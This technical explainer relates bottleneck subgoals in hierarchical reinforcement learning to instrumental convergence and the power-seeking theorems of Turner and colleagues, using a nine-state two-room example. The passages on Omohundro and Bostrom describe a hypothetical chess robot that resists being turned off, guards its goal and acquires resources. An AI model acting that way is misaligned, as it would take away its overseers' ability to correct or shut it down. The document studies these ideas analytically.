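# Bottleneck subgoals and instrumental convergence in learning agents

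## Subgoals, options and instrumental goals: the background

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Trial and error is slow on long tasks, so hierarchical reinforcement learning methods have the agent learn shorter stretches of behaviour and then combine them. Each stretch needs a subgoal to aim for. A common choice is a bottleneck state, which many good paths between other states must pass through; the usual example is a doorway.

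Instrumental convergence comes from a different literature, on the risks of advanced AI. It is the claim that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, serve almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. A doorway looks like a small example, since many different tasks involve going through it. How well it fits depends on what each literature means by "useful".

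### A house with nine positions

A robot in a two-room house makes a toy example small enough to check by hand. The left room has four positions, L1 to L4, and the right room has four, R1 to R4. The robot can move between any two positions in the same room in one step. One doorway, D, joins the rooms and connects only to L1 and R1, so there are nine states in total. Every move succeeds and can be reversed, and the robot can always stay where it is. It therefore has four choices at L2 (stay, or go to L1, L3 or L4), five at L1 and three at D.

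Adding rewards turns the house into a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states (here the nine positions), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards. At every time step the agent observes its state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. In the house every probability is 0 or 1, but an MDP can also have random transitions. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses a grid of rooms for its experiments in which a move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in one of the other three directions otherwise.

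The reward function assigns the numbers, and it alone specifies the final goal. Moving a reward of 1 from arriving at R3 to arriving at L4 gives the robot a different task in the same house. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) call an environment without a reward function, like the house on its own, a "rewardless MDP", because they study what agents would do on one map under many different reward functions.

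A policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, in which the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards.

Suppose the robot starts at L2 and the only reward is 1 for arriving at R3, where the task ends. The shortest route is L2, L1, D, R1, R3. The reward comes on the fourth move, so the route is worth γ³, which is 0.729 if γ is 0.9 and 0.125 if γ is 0.5. Now suppose that arriving at L3, one move from L2, gives a reward of 0.2 and also ends the task. The best policy still goes through the doorway if γ is 0.9, but if γ is 0.5 it goes to L3 and stays in the left room. The best policy changes at a γ of about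 0.58, where γ³ equals 0.2. So even when the map and rewards are fixed, whether an agent uses a doorway can depend on how much it discounts future rewards.

The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on. Under the best policy, values obey the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value to the maximum, over all available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. With γ at 0.9 and R3 as the only goal, R1 is worth 1, D 0.9, L1 0.81 and L2 0.729. A planning program that starts with all values at zero and applies the equation repeatedly fills in these values backwards from the goal, one state further per sweep, so it reaches L2 on the fourth sweep.

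### Options: actions that last

An option shortens that chain. Sutton and colleagues define it by three components: the set of states where the option may start, a policy to follow while the option runs, and a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there. An option for leaving the left room could start anywhere in L1 to L4. Its policy takes the agent to L1 and then to D. It stops at D with probability 1 and anywhere else in the left room with probability 0.

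A hierarchical agent has a higher-level policy that chooses among options the way an ordinary policy chooses among actions. It picks one of the options available in the current state, follows it until it stops, and then picks again. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this scheme "call-and-return" in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Single actions are treated as options that last one step. Sutton and colleagues also consider an agent that re-evaluates at every step and drops an option midway when switching is worth more, and they prove that this improves on following each option until it stops.

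In planning, an option acts like one long move. Its value is the reward collected on the way plus γᵏ times the value of the state where it stops, where k is the number of steps it took. From L2 the door option takes two steps, so it is worth 0.9² × 0.9 = 0.729, the same as before, but this value now appears on the third sweep instead of the fourth.

That saving is small because the house is small. Sutton and colleagues measured larger savings in a grid of four rooms with eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two hallways. With single actions only, accurate values spread one cell per sweep. With the hallway options and a hallway as the goal, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem because none of them stopped at the goal. Hallway options and single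 actions together gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep.

They repeated the comparison with an agent that had to learn by trial and error, starting from a corner of the grid. With hallway options, it reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent that had only hallway options did worse in the long run than the agents that could also take single steps.

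The doorways in these experiments only sped things up. Sutton and colleagues point out that an agent can ultimately do as well with single actions as with options, so an option for reaching a doorway cannot raise the best achievable return. It can, however, lower the return the agent actually gets. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a decomposition poorly suited to the task may slow learning or leave the agent with a worse policy.

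An option's subgoal is a state or condition that the agent trains the option to reach. Sutton and colleagues express it as a bonus that depends on where the option stops. For a hallway option, they set the bonus to 1 at the target hallway and 0 at the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. The option's policy then learns to maximise the reward on the way plus the bonus at the end. They tested this with an agent that acted at random, with all task rewards at zero and no goal in the grid, and the learned values for the hallway options still converged on the correct ones. An agent can thus learn to reach a hallway before it has any task that requires going through it.

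Someone still has to choose subgoals such as the doorway. Sutton and colleagues assumed the subgoals were given and said they were leaving aside "the larger question" of their source. Much of the later work on option discovery that Klissarov and colleagues survey tries to answer that question. One approach is to detect bottlenecks from the pattern of transitions between states.

### Instrumental goals

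The claim about final goals goes back to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. His example is a robot that plays chess. If someone turns it off, it plays no more games, so nearly anything that leads to being turned off scores very low by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. It will try to improve itself because better algorithms would improve its play in all its future games. It will protect its goal because changing the goal would mean less chess. It will also acquire more space, time, matter and energy because these would let it play more chess.

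The classic instrumental goals are self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement and resource acquisition, and the same pattern of argument produces all of them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces each to a conditional, roughly: if your goal is to play good chess, and resources help you play better chess, then try to get resources. Almost any other goal can replace chess, provided the middle clause stays true, and most disputes about the thesis are about how often it does. Omohundro allows for exceptions, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) he describes three cases in which an agent would change its own goal. In one, a game-theoretic case, an agent might add a taste for retaliation to its goals and show this to its rivals as a deterrent.

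Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual formulation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that several instrumental values raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

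Each goal on Bostrom's list is useful only under certain conditions. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose final goals extend into the future, and an agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any particular body. Cognitive enhancement takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need it. Resource acquisition is worthwhile when technology makes it easy, but may not be for an agent with rivals of similar strength. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it.

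The literature on instrumental goals also uses the word "subgoal", but with a different meaning. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the chess robot "will therefore develop subgoals to acquire more computational power and money". The robot derives these subgoals from its final goal and would have no reason to pursue them without it. The hallway subgoal of Sutton and colleagues is a target that earns the agent a bonus during training, and the agent can learn to reach it without having any final goal. Bostrom makes a related point when he restricts goal preservation to final goals, writing that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more.

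In the nine-state world, whether the doorway is useful for "a wide range" of final goals, and so counts as convergent, depends on where the agent stands and how the goals are distributed across the map. Suppose the robot stands at L2 and its final goal is to reach one of the other eight positions. It must go through D to reach R1, R2, R3 or R4. The doorway is no help in reaching L1, L3 or L4, and in the remaining case D is itself the destination. The doorway is therefore a means to four of the eight goals, which is far from almost any. The share would be higher if the right room were larger, and lower for an agent that started in the larger room.

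### One sentence that joins the two

Turner and colleagues set out to make the thesis precise, using terms close to Bostrom's. An action is instrumental to an objective when it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps achieve a range of objectives. One of their examples is avoiding death in an Atari game, which helps both a player that wants to finish the game and one that only seeks novelty.

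In their survey of related work, they then write that Menache and colleagues "identify and navigate towards convergently instrumental bottleneck states". They give no argument for applying "convergently instrumental", a term from the safety literature, to the bottlenecks of hierarchical reinforcement learning.

The cited work, *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002), treats an MDP as a network and looks for states where many paths coincide. The agent then learns an option for reaching each of these states, with an artificial reward for getting there. Menache and colleagues aim to speed up learning and do not describe these states as convergently instrumental. In their two-room experiments, the agent starts each trial at a random position in the left room, and the only reward is at a fixed goal in the right room. These trials show that a doorway helps an agent whose goal lies beyond it,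 which is weaker than what Bostrom's definition requires.

The label still has some justification. Menache and colleagues choose bottlenecks because these states separate loosely connected parts of the state space, so an agent that can reach them will search the whole space more efficiently. That reason does not depend on any particular goal. Being able to reach bottlenecks would therefore be somewhat useful to an agent that expected its goals to turn up anywhere in the house, but how useful has to be calculated and cannot be inferred from the label alone.

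### Three ways to ask whether a doorway matters

Part of the trouble is that "useful state" can mean several things. One is traffic, or how many paths use the state. Every route from one room of the nine-state world to the other passes through D, and a search for bottlenecks detects this kind of traffic. Traffic depends only on the map, so an observer can determine it without knowing any agent's goals.

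A separate property of a state is its reach, meaning how much an agent can get to or achieve from there. The doorway offers only three next moves, the fewest of any position in the house, but it is the only position within two moves of all the others. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, averages the best return an agent could achieve from a state over many possible reward functions. Empowerment, another measure, comes from information theory and captures how much influence an agent's actions have on where it ends up. Neither measure counts the paths that run through a state, so a bottleneck won't necessarily score high on either.

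Pursuit is whether a trained agent will in fact head for the state. We can't determine this from a map alone, because it also depends on the rewards the agent met in training, its discount rate, and any bonus it received for reaching doorways. We also can't infer it from theorems about optimal policies without further argument, since trained agents are seldom optimal. Turner and colleagues prove their results for optimal policies and leave the translation to "learned, real-world policies" to future work.

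## How option-discovery methods find bottlenecks

Klissarov and colleagues' survey uses one template to describe all option-discovery methods based on bottlenecks. The agent records its moves between states, and an analysis of this record identifies a set of bottleneck states. For each bottleneck, the agent learns an option using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it. By default, the option can start in any state, and it ends at the bottleneck. The methods differ mainly in the analysis, and the survey covers diverse density, graph cuts and betweenness.

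### Diverse density

An agent that has solved a task several times can compare its successful runs with its failed ones. A doorway on the way to the goal should appear in every successful run and in fewer of the failed ones. McGovern and Barto (2001) based a method on this idea in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*. The method uses whole trajectories, each a list of the states the agent visited in one run, and counts a trajectory as a success if it reached the goal and a failure otherwise.

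Klissarov and colleagues give a simplified form of the score. For each success, take the share of the trajectory that the agent spent in a given state. For each failure, take 1 minus that share. The state's diverse density is the product of all these numbers. Suppose the robot in the nine-state world has R3 as its goal and has made four runs:

| Run | States visited | Factor for L1 | Factor for D | Factor for R1 |
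|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | L2, L1, D, R1, R3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Success | L4, L1, D, R1, R3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Failure | L3, L1, L2, L4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure | L3, L1, D, R1, R2, R1, R4, R1 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 5/8 |
| Product | | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

D scores highest of the three. L1 scores lower because the robot also visited it in a run that never left the left room, and R1 scores lower because the robot can wander around the right room without finding R3. The goal scores 0.04 because no failed run contains it, but it needs no new option because the robot is already trying to reach it. States that score above a threshold become subgoals, so a threshold of 0.03 would give the robot one new option, for reaching D.

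The simplified score is zero for any state missing from even one successful run. In a house with two doors, a robot that had succeeded once through each door would therefore identify neither as a bottleneck.

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, object that the method also requires the agent to have solved the task at least once, and usually many times, before the comparison is informative. They add that the method can't find bottlenecks that lie off the path to the goal. If the robot's goal were L4, for example, it could succeed from L2 or L3 without going through D, and D would score zero as soon as one successful run stayed in the left room.

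### Q-Cut

Menache and colleagues wanted to find bottlenecks earlier in learning, so they analysed the network of all the moves an agent has made. Each state the agent has visited is a node, and each move it has made from one state to another is an arc. An arc's capacity is the number of times the agent made that move divided by the number of times it visited the state where the move began.

In experiments comparing three ways to set arc capacities, relative frequency identified bottlenecks best. Raw counts would give arcs near the start high capacities, because the agent wanders there a lot before it has learned anything. Giving every arc a capacity of 1 would treat rare and common moves alike.

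The next step treats each arc as a pipe with a limited capacity. The maximum flow is the most that can run from a source state to a target state without exceeding any arc's capacity. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal disconnects the source from the target. The smallest total capacity of any cut equals the maximum flow, so a standard flow algorithm also finds a minimum-capacity cut.

Suppose the robot in the nine-state world has wandered for a long time, choosing with equal probability among its available moves, including staying put. It has five choices at L1 and three at D, so the arc from L1 to D has capacity 1/5 and the arc from D to R1 has capacity 1/3. With L3 as the source and R3 as the target, all flow has to use both arcs, and the minimum cut is the single arc from L1 to D. Separating L3 from its neighbours would require cutting arcs with a total capacity of 3/4. Menache and colleagues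 take the state at the far end of each cut arc as the bottleneck, here D. Running the flow in the opposite direction cuts the arc from R1 to D and also identifies D.

The agent keeps a cut only if its quality exceeds a threshold. Menache and colleagues define quality as the number of states on the source side times the number on the target side, divided by the number of arcs from the source side to the target side. The doorway cut has four states on one side, five on the other and one such arc, so its quality is 20. A cut that separated R3 from everything else would have a quality of 8 × 1 / 3, or about 2.7.

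After accepting a cut, the agent learns an option that leads to the bottleneck from every state on the source side. It can compute the best route by replaying its stored moves, so it doesn't have to explore further.

Menache and colleagues compared Q-Cut with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward for each action in each state. They used two-room mazes, one with a single passage between the rooms and one with two. Moves succeeded with probability 0.9, and the agent ran the cut procedure every 1,000 steps, with the goal in the right room as the target and a random state in the left room as the source. Averaged over 50 runs, Q-Cut was noticeably faster within two or three episodes and close to optimal after 20 to 30. They report that McGovern and Barto's method needed about 25 episodes for a significant improvement in the single-passage maze. After 25 episodes, the Q-learning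 agent had mostly explored the left room, while the Q-Cut agent had visited the passages more than any other states.

This setup suits the method because the source and the target are always on opposite sides of the wall. Q-Cut handles the two-passage maze better than the simplified diverse density would. Menache and colleagues explain that the cut picks out both passages even if the agent has used one of them in most of its trials.

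In larger mazes, a single cut through everything the agent has seen is less likely to find a good bottleneck. Menache and colleagues therefore split the map at each bottleneck the agent finds and then cut each piece separately. In their tests in a six-room maze, the agent found its first bottleneck on average halfway through the first episode and two more by the middle of the second, before it knew where the goal was.

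### Betweenness

Şimşek and Barto argue that graph cuts find doorways only indirectly. In their view a doorway is a good subgoal because it lies between many pairs of starting points and destinations, so they count those pairs. The data are the full graph of the environment. It has an edge from one state to another if some action can cause that move, and the weight on the edge is the expected cost of the move. Each state v then gets a score:

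b(v) = Σ (σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ) × wₛₜ

The sum runs over all pairs of a start s and a destination t, where s, t and v are all different. Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and wₛₜ is a weight for the pair. When all the weights are equal, the score is betweenness, a measure that network researchers already used.

For each state in the nine-state world, the other eight states form 28 pairs, ignoring direction because every move is reversible. Every pair has exactly one shortest path. The doorway, D, lies on the shortest path between every pair with one state in each room, which is 4 × 4 = 16 of the 28 pairs. L1 lies on the shortest paths from L2, L3 and L4 to D and the four right-hand states, which is 3 × 5 = 15 of 28, and R1 has the same score by symmetry. The remaining six states lie on no shortest path between other states.

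Şimşek and Barto make a state a subgoal if it scores higher than its immediate neighbours. D scores 16, one pair more than its neighbours' 15, so it is the only subgoal. But in their own two-room grid, the two cells beside the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway itself.

If both rooms have n positions, the doorway is on the path between n × n crossing pairs, and the position next to it is on the path between (n − 1) × (n + 1), which is always one fewer. But in a grid, some trips within a room also pass through the cell beside the door, and these can more than make up for the missing pair. In the nine-state world, no trip within a room passes through L1, because every position in a room is one step from every other.

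The agent then learns an option for each subgoal. It may start the option only from a limited set of states nearest to the subgoal. The option follows the best route to the subgoal and stops when the agent reaches it or leaves the set.

To test the options, Şimşek and Barto gave agents 100 different tasks in the two-room grid, each with a goal cell drawn uniformly at random and random starting positions. The reward was −0.001 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. One agent had only single moves, another also had the betweenness options, and a control agent had the same number of options, aimed at randomly chosen subgoals. They plotted each agent's total steps against the number of episodes completed. They describe the gain from betweenness options over single moves as "a big improvement" but don't give a number. Random options helped in some of their test environments, but by much less.

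The control agent is important because any long action can speed up exploration. In an earlier technical report, *Betweenness Centrality as a Basis for Forming Skills*, Şimşek and Barto (2007) found that random options in a four-room grid did worse than betweenness options but still improved learning "remarkably" over single moves. So only part of the speed-up in these experiments came from aiming options at bottlenecks, and the rest came from having options at all.

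That earlier report scores a state for one starting position by counting the destinations that the agent would reach through it. This comes closer to measuring how useful a waypoint is to a particular agent. From L2, the shortest paths to five of the seven other destinations pass through L1, and those to four of the seven pass through D. L1 is therefore the more useful waypoint for a robot at L2, even though D has the higher total over all starting positions.

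The 2007 method keeps any state whose share reaches a threshold from at least one starting position. It then drops any state with less total support than a qualifying neighbour. With a threshold of 0.5 in the nine-state world, L1, D and R1 all qualify, but only D remains after the second step. With a threshold of 0.6, D doesn't qualify, and the robot gets options for L1 and R1 instead. In their four-room grid, Şimşek and Barto found that changing the threshold mainly affected how many states an option could start from and had little effect on the kind of option.

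### Limits of scale

Computing betweenness requires the whole graph, and in a graph without edge weights the computing time grows with the number of states times the number of edges. Şimşek and Barto (2008) present the measure mainly as a definition of a useful subgoal and as a guide for algorithms that need less computation. They sketch one such algorithm, which they call a proof of concept. An agent takes 40,000 random steps and builds a new small graph from every 1,000. A state becomes a subgoal if at least ten of these graphs include it and it is a local maximum of betweenness in at least a fifth of those.

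Global cuts can also fail to single out useful subgoals. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) gives the example of a grid with one extra link between two distant cells. Those two cells are obvious subgoals, but any cut of the whole grid either leaves the link uncut or also runs along many ordinary cells. In the cut the paper shows, 20 other cells border the dividing line.

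The L-Cut method divides only a graph of the agent's most recent moves, 500 of them in the experiments, so the computing time per cut depends on the number of moves and doesn't grow with the environment. Because a small sample can be misleading, the agent accepts a state as a subgoal only if it repeatedly lies on the dividing line. In a two-room grid, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials, which was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16.

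These methods help little when an agent sees camera images or moves through continuous space, where it may never visit the same state twice. In *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues wrote that finding bottlenecks requires global statistics of the environment and is hard to scale. They noted that newer work had moved towards training the whole system at once and letting subgoals emerge.

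More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies bottlenecks that an agent must pass but that earn no reward, like the doorway in the nine-state world. Its main test is a grid where four agents must block laser beams for one another to reach the exits. MASER and HAVEN, two recent algorithms that generate their own subgoals, did no better than VDN, a method without subgoals that had already failed on this task. Once Molinghen and Lenaerts removed the unrewarded bottlenecks, both algorithms solved it.

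They conclude that the older methods wouldn't help such an agent. Diverse density needs successful runs, and there were none in this environment. They also rule out graph-based methods because these scale poorly with the number of states.

Klissarov and colleagues also find in their survey that most bottleneck methods need an explicit graph of separate states and struggle with large, continuous problems. They recommend spectral methods as a more scalable route. These methods describe the environment's connections as a matrix and use its eigenvectors, which capture how movement spreads through the environment. Neural networks can approximate the eigenvectors without an explicit graph, and researchers have used the resulting options in 3D navigation and Atari games. Klissarov and colleagues also note that, with a few exceptions, there is no good theoretical understanding of how aiming for bottlenecks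 contributes to higher reward or faster planning.

### The goals behind each score

The same survey describes bottlenecks as "largely task-agnostic", because they depend on how states connect and not on where the rewards are. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto similarly call the doorway "useful regardless of what the agent needs to do in the other room". This assumes that the agent needs to do something in the other room, and all the scores above depend on a similar assumption about where agents start and where they want to go.

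Diverse density depends on the single task the agent trains on, since that task determines which runs count as successes. As Şimşek and Barto recount, Martin Stolle and Doina Precup later looked for subgoals in trajectories from many tasks with different starts and goals. As the number of tasks grows, these subgoals become more like the ones betweenness identifies. But the agent must first learn the best policy for each task.

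In Q-Cut, the assumption is in the choice of source and target. If both are in the left room of the nine-state world, say L3 and L4, the minimum cut has a capacity of 0.7 and separates L4 from everything else. Its quality is about 2.7, so any threshold strict enough to reject trivial cuts would reject it, and the agent would learn nothing about the doorway. Molinghen and Lenaerts build the assumption into their definition of a bottleneck as a minimum cut between a given set of starting states and a given set of goal states.

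A cut can also isolate a region that no task requires. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto point out that minimising only a cut's capacity favours splitting off a few states, such as one corner of a grid. The quality factor in Q-Cut protects against small pieces, but it depends only on how many states each piece has and how many arcs join them. The doorway cut would still score 20 even if no task ever led into the right room. This matters little when the target is the agent's actual goal, but it matters more in the six-room version, where the agent picks targets by their distance from the source.

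Of the three, only betweenness has an explicit term for the assumption, the weight wₛₜ. Şimşek and Barto say that the weights can reflect a reward function or a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In tic-tac-toe, they gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position then gave the agent two ways to set up a fork, a double threat that wins on the next turn. Most of their other examples use equal weights, which assumes that all starts are equally likely, as are all destinations. In their two-room experiment, they drew goals uniformly at random, so they tested the options on nearly the same distribution that the score assumes.

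If the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, a state's betweenness score is the chance that the shortest route for a randomly drawn task passes through it, with ties split evenly between routes. The score therefore depends on a distribution over tasks, much as the results of Turner and colleagues depend on a distribution over reward functions.

The distribution of tasks can change the doorway's score a great deal. Suppose the robot's start and destination are two different positions in the rooms, never D, and the destination is in the other room with probability p. All positions within a room are equally likely. Then D is on the route with probability p, and L1 is a waypoint with probability 0.75p. If the destination is equally likely to be any of the other seven positions, p is 4/7, the same share as 16 of 28. If the destination is in the other room on one task in a hundred, D's score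 drops to 0.01.

D still scores higher than its neighbours at 0.01, as it would for any p above zero. The rule that picks local maxima would therefore give the robot a doorway option even if 99 of its 100 tasks kept it in one room. A cut-off of 0.1, the value Şimşek and Barto used in one of their four-room tests, would exclude the option.

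## What the power-seeking theorems say about waypoints

Like weighted betweenness, the theorems of Turner and colleagues depend on a distribution of goals, but they are about other quantities: how often an action is optimal, how much an agent can achieve from a state, and where an agent ends up. The first of these is closest to what a bottleneck search measures, and their main theorem is about where an agent ends up.

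### Visit distributions and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's behaviour by a visit distribution, a list of the discounted number of time steps the agent spends in each state under a given policy. Suppose the robot in the nine-state world takes the shortest route from L2 to R3 and then stays there, with γ at 0.9. The entries are 1 for L2, 0.9 for L1, 0.81 for D, 0.729 for R1 and 6.561 for R3. The last entry is large because it sums the discounts for every time step from the robot's arrival onward, 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ and so on. The entries sum to 1/(1 − γ) under any policy, which is 10 here.

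The value of the policy is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward in its state. In the earlier examples, the robot received one reward on arrival and the task ended. Turner and colleagues instead attach a reward to being in a state, and the agent collects it at every step it spends there. A robot with a reward of 1 at R3 and 0 elsewhere does best to go to R3 and stay.

The map alone determines which visit distributions an agent can bring about from a given state. Turner and colleagues loosely call these distributions the agent's "options", but "futures" avoids confusion with options in the sense of Sutton and colleagues. Some futures are never the single best choice, whatever the rewards. For example, moving back and forth between L2 and L3 forever can't beat staying in whichever of the two has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such futures dominated, and their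 proofs can mostly ignore them.

The optimality probability of an action in a given state is the probability that the action is optimal there when the goal is drawn from a given distribution. Suppose one of the nine positions, each equally likely, has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. From L2, going to L1 is optimal for six of the nine goals (L1, D and the whole right room). Staying, going to L3 and going to L4 are each optimal for one goal. These shares are the same at every γ between 0 and 1, because the shortest route to a single goal is always optimal.

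Turner and colleagues define the same probability for a set of futures, so we can calculate it for the futures that pass through the doorway, D. From L2, the best future visits D for five of the nine goals, or four if D itself isn't counted as a goal. If the goal is equally likely to be any of the seven positions other than L2 and D, the probability is 4/7. D has the same share in the single-start score that Şimşek and Barto used in 2007.

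Optimality probability matches betweenness here because, with one rewarded state and moves that always succeed, the optimal routes are the shortest routes that betweenness counts. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this connection. The two measures differ only when several shortest routes tie, because optimality probability gives a state full credit if any of those routes passes through it.

### POWER in the nine-state world

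POWER measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of state s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over the goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1 and puts it on the same scale as the rewards.

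With a single rewarded state d moves away, the robot collects nothing for d steps and then 1 at every step, so V* is γᵈ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves γᵈ⁻¹. For R3 seen from L2, this is 0.9³ = 0.729, the same as the value of that route when the task ended on arrival. A goal at the robot's own position contributes 1, because the robot can simply stay. When each of the nine positions is equally likely to be the goal,

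POWER(s, γ) = (1/9) × [1 + Σ γᵈ⁻¹]

where the sum runs over the other eight positions.

From D, two positions are one move away and six are two moves away, so its POWER is (3 + 6γ)/9. From L1, four positions are one move away, one is two moves away and three are three moves away, which gives (5 + γ + 3γ²)/9. The same count for L2 gives (4 + γ + γ² + 3γ³)/9.

| γ | D | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
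| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.569 |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.877 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.987 |

R1 has the same POWER as L1, and the other positions in both rooms have the same POWER as L2. The doorway has more POWER than L1 only when γ is between 2/3 and 1, where 3γ² − 5γ + 2 is negative. The difference is largest at γ = 5/6, where it is only 0.009. When γ is below about 0.215, the doorway has the lowest POWER in the house.

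The formula explains this pattern. When γ is near 0, POWER depends only on the positions the robot can occupy at the next step. D has three of these, L1 has five and L2 has four. When γ is near 1, POWER is roughly 1 minus a small penalty that grows with the total distance to all other positions. That total is 14 moves from D, 15 from L1 and 20 from L2. Network researchers say that a position with a small total distance has high closeness, which is a different property from betweenness.

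So a farsighted robot has the most POWER at the doorway because the doorway is central, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of routes through it. Betweenness also ranks the doorway first in this house, but at every discount rate, because it doesn't depend on γ.

### Why a copy wins the vote

POWER also depends on the goal distribution. If the only possible goal is L3, then L3 has more POWER than D at any γ below 1. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues consider every version of a goal distribution that results from permuting which states get which rewards. They call this collection the distribution's orbit. For the reward function with 1 at L3 and 0 elsewhere, the orbit has nine members, one for each state where the 1 could go.

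They then compare two states by counting how many distributions in an orbit give each state more POWER than the other, ignoring ties. State s has at least as much POWER as state s′ for "most" distributions if its count is at least as high as that of s′ in every orbit. They note in a footnote that this gives every permutation equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

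Two pairs of states in their running example show how one state can be guaranteed to rank at least as high as another. Call the left pair P and Q and the right pair X and Y. An agent at P can stay there or move to Q, but from Q it can only return to P. An agent at X can stay there or move to Y, and at Y it can either stay or go back. If P swaps places with X and Q swaps places with Y, every future available at P turns into one available at X. Staying at P becomes staying at X, and alternating between P and Q becomes alternating between X and Y. X also has a future with no match at P, which is to move to Y and stay there. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the set of futures at X contains a copy of the set at P.

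Treat these four states as the whole environment, and suppose that two of them have a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. There are six ways to place the rewards:

| Rewarded states | POWER at P | POWER at X | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1 | 0 | P |
| X and Y | 0 | 1 | X |
| Q and X | 1/(1 + γ) | 1 | X |
| Q and Y | 1/(1 + γ) | 1 | X |
| P and X | 1 | 1 | tie |
| P and Y | 1 | 1 | tie |

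Three reward placements favour X and one favours P at every γ between 0 and 1. The swap turns the placement that favours P into the one that rewards X and Y, which favours X.

The general proof pairs up votes in the same way. Suppose the futures at s contain a copy of the futures at s′ under some swap of states, and take any reward function R under which s′ is worth more than s. Now apply the swap to the rewards:

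1. The best future at s′ under R has a copy at s. Under the swapped rewards, the copy earns what the original earned, so s is now worth at least what s′ was worth before.
2. Every future at s′ also has a copy at s. Under the swapped rewards, a future at s′ earns what its copy earned under R, so s′ is now worth at most what s was worth before.
3. Since s′ was worth more than s before the swap, s is now worth more than s′.

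Every reward function that favours s′ therefore has a partner that favours s. No two share a partner, because applying the swap again recovers the original. So at least as many reward functions favour s as favour s′. The same argument applies to distributions over reward functions, with values averaged over each distribution.

This is Proposition 6.6 in the paper. It holds for every γ from 0 to 1 and requires a copy only of the non-dominated futures at s′. If s also has a non-dominated future outside the copy, as X does, the reverse claim is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

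The proposition can't rank the doorway against any other position in the house. Every position is equally likely to be the goal in the POWER table, so permuting the rewards doesn't change the goal distribution, and its orbit has one member. If D's futures contained a copy of L1's, D would have at least as much POWER as L1 at every γ, and vice versa. But their order reverses at γ = 2/3, so neither position's futures contain a copy of the other's. The same reasoning applies to D and L2, whose order reverses at about γ = 0.215.

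Proposition 6.9 extends the argument from states to actions. Suppose an agent can take action a or action a′, and the futures after a contain a copy of the futures after a′. Then for most goal distributions, a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ if the agent can't return to its current state after a′. Action a is also at least as likely to be optimal if the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them now. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot in a room with a vase, breaking the vase closes off futures and opens none, so optimal policies tend not to break it right away.

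Both provisos concern moves that commit the agent. In the nine-state world, the robot can undo every move and can reach the same states whichever move it makes. Neither half of Proposition 6.9 therefore applies to any pair of moves in the house, including going to the doorway and staying in the room.

### Where optimal agents end up

Turner and colleagues call the symmetries behind these two propositions "hard-to-satisfy". Their main result, Theorem 6.13, needs less symmetry but covers only γ = 1. In that case the agent maximises its average reward per step over unlimited time, so rewards it collects on the way to its final position do not matter.

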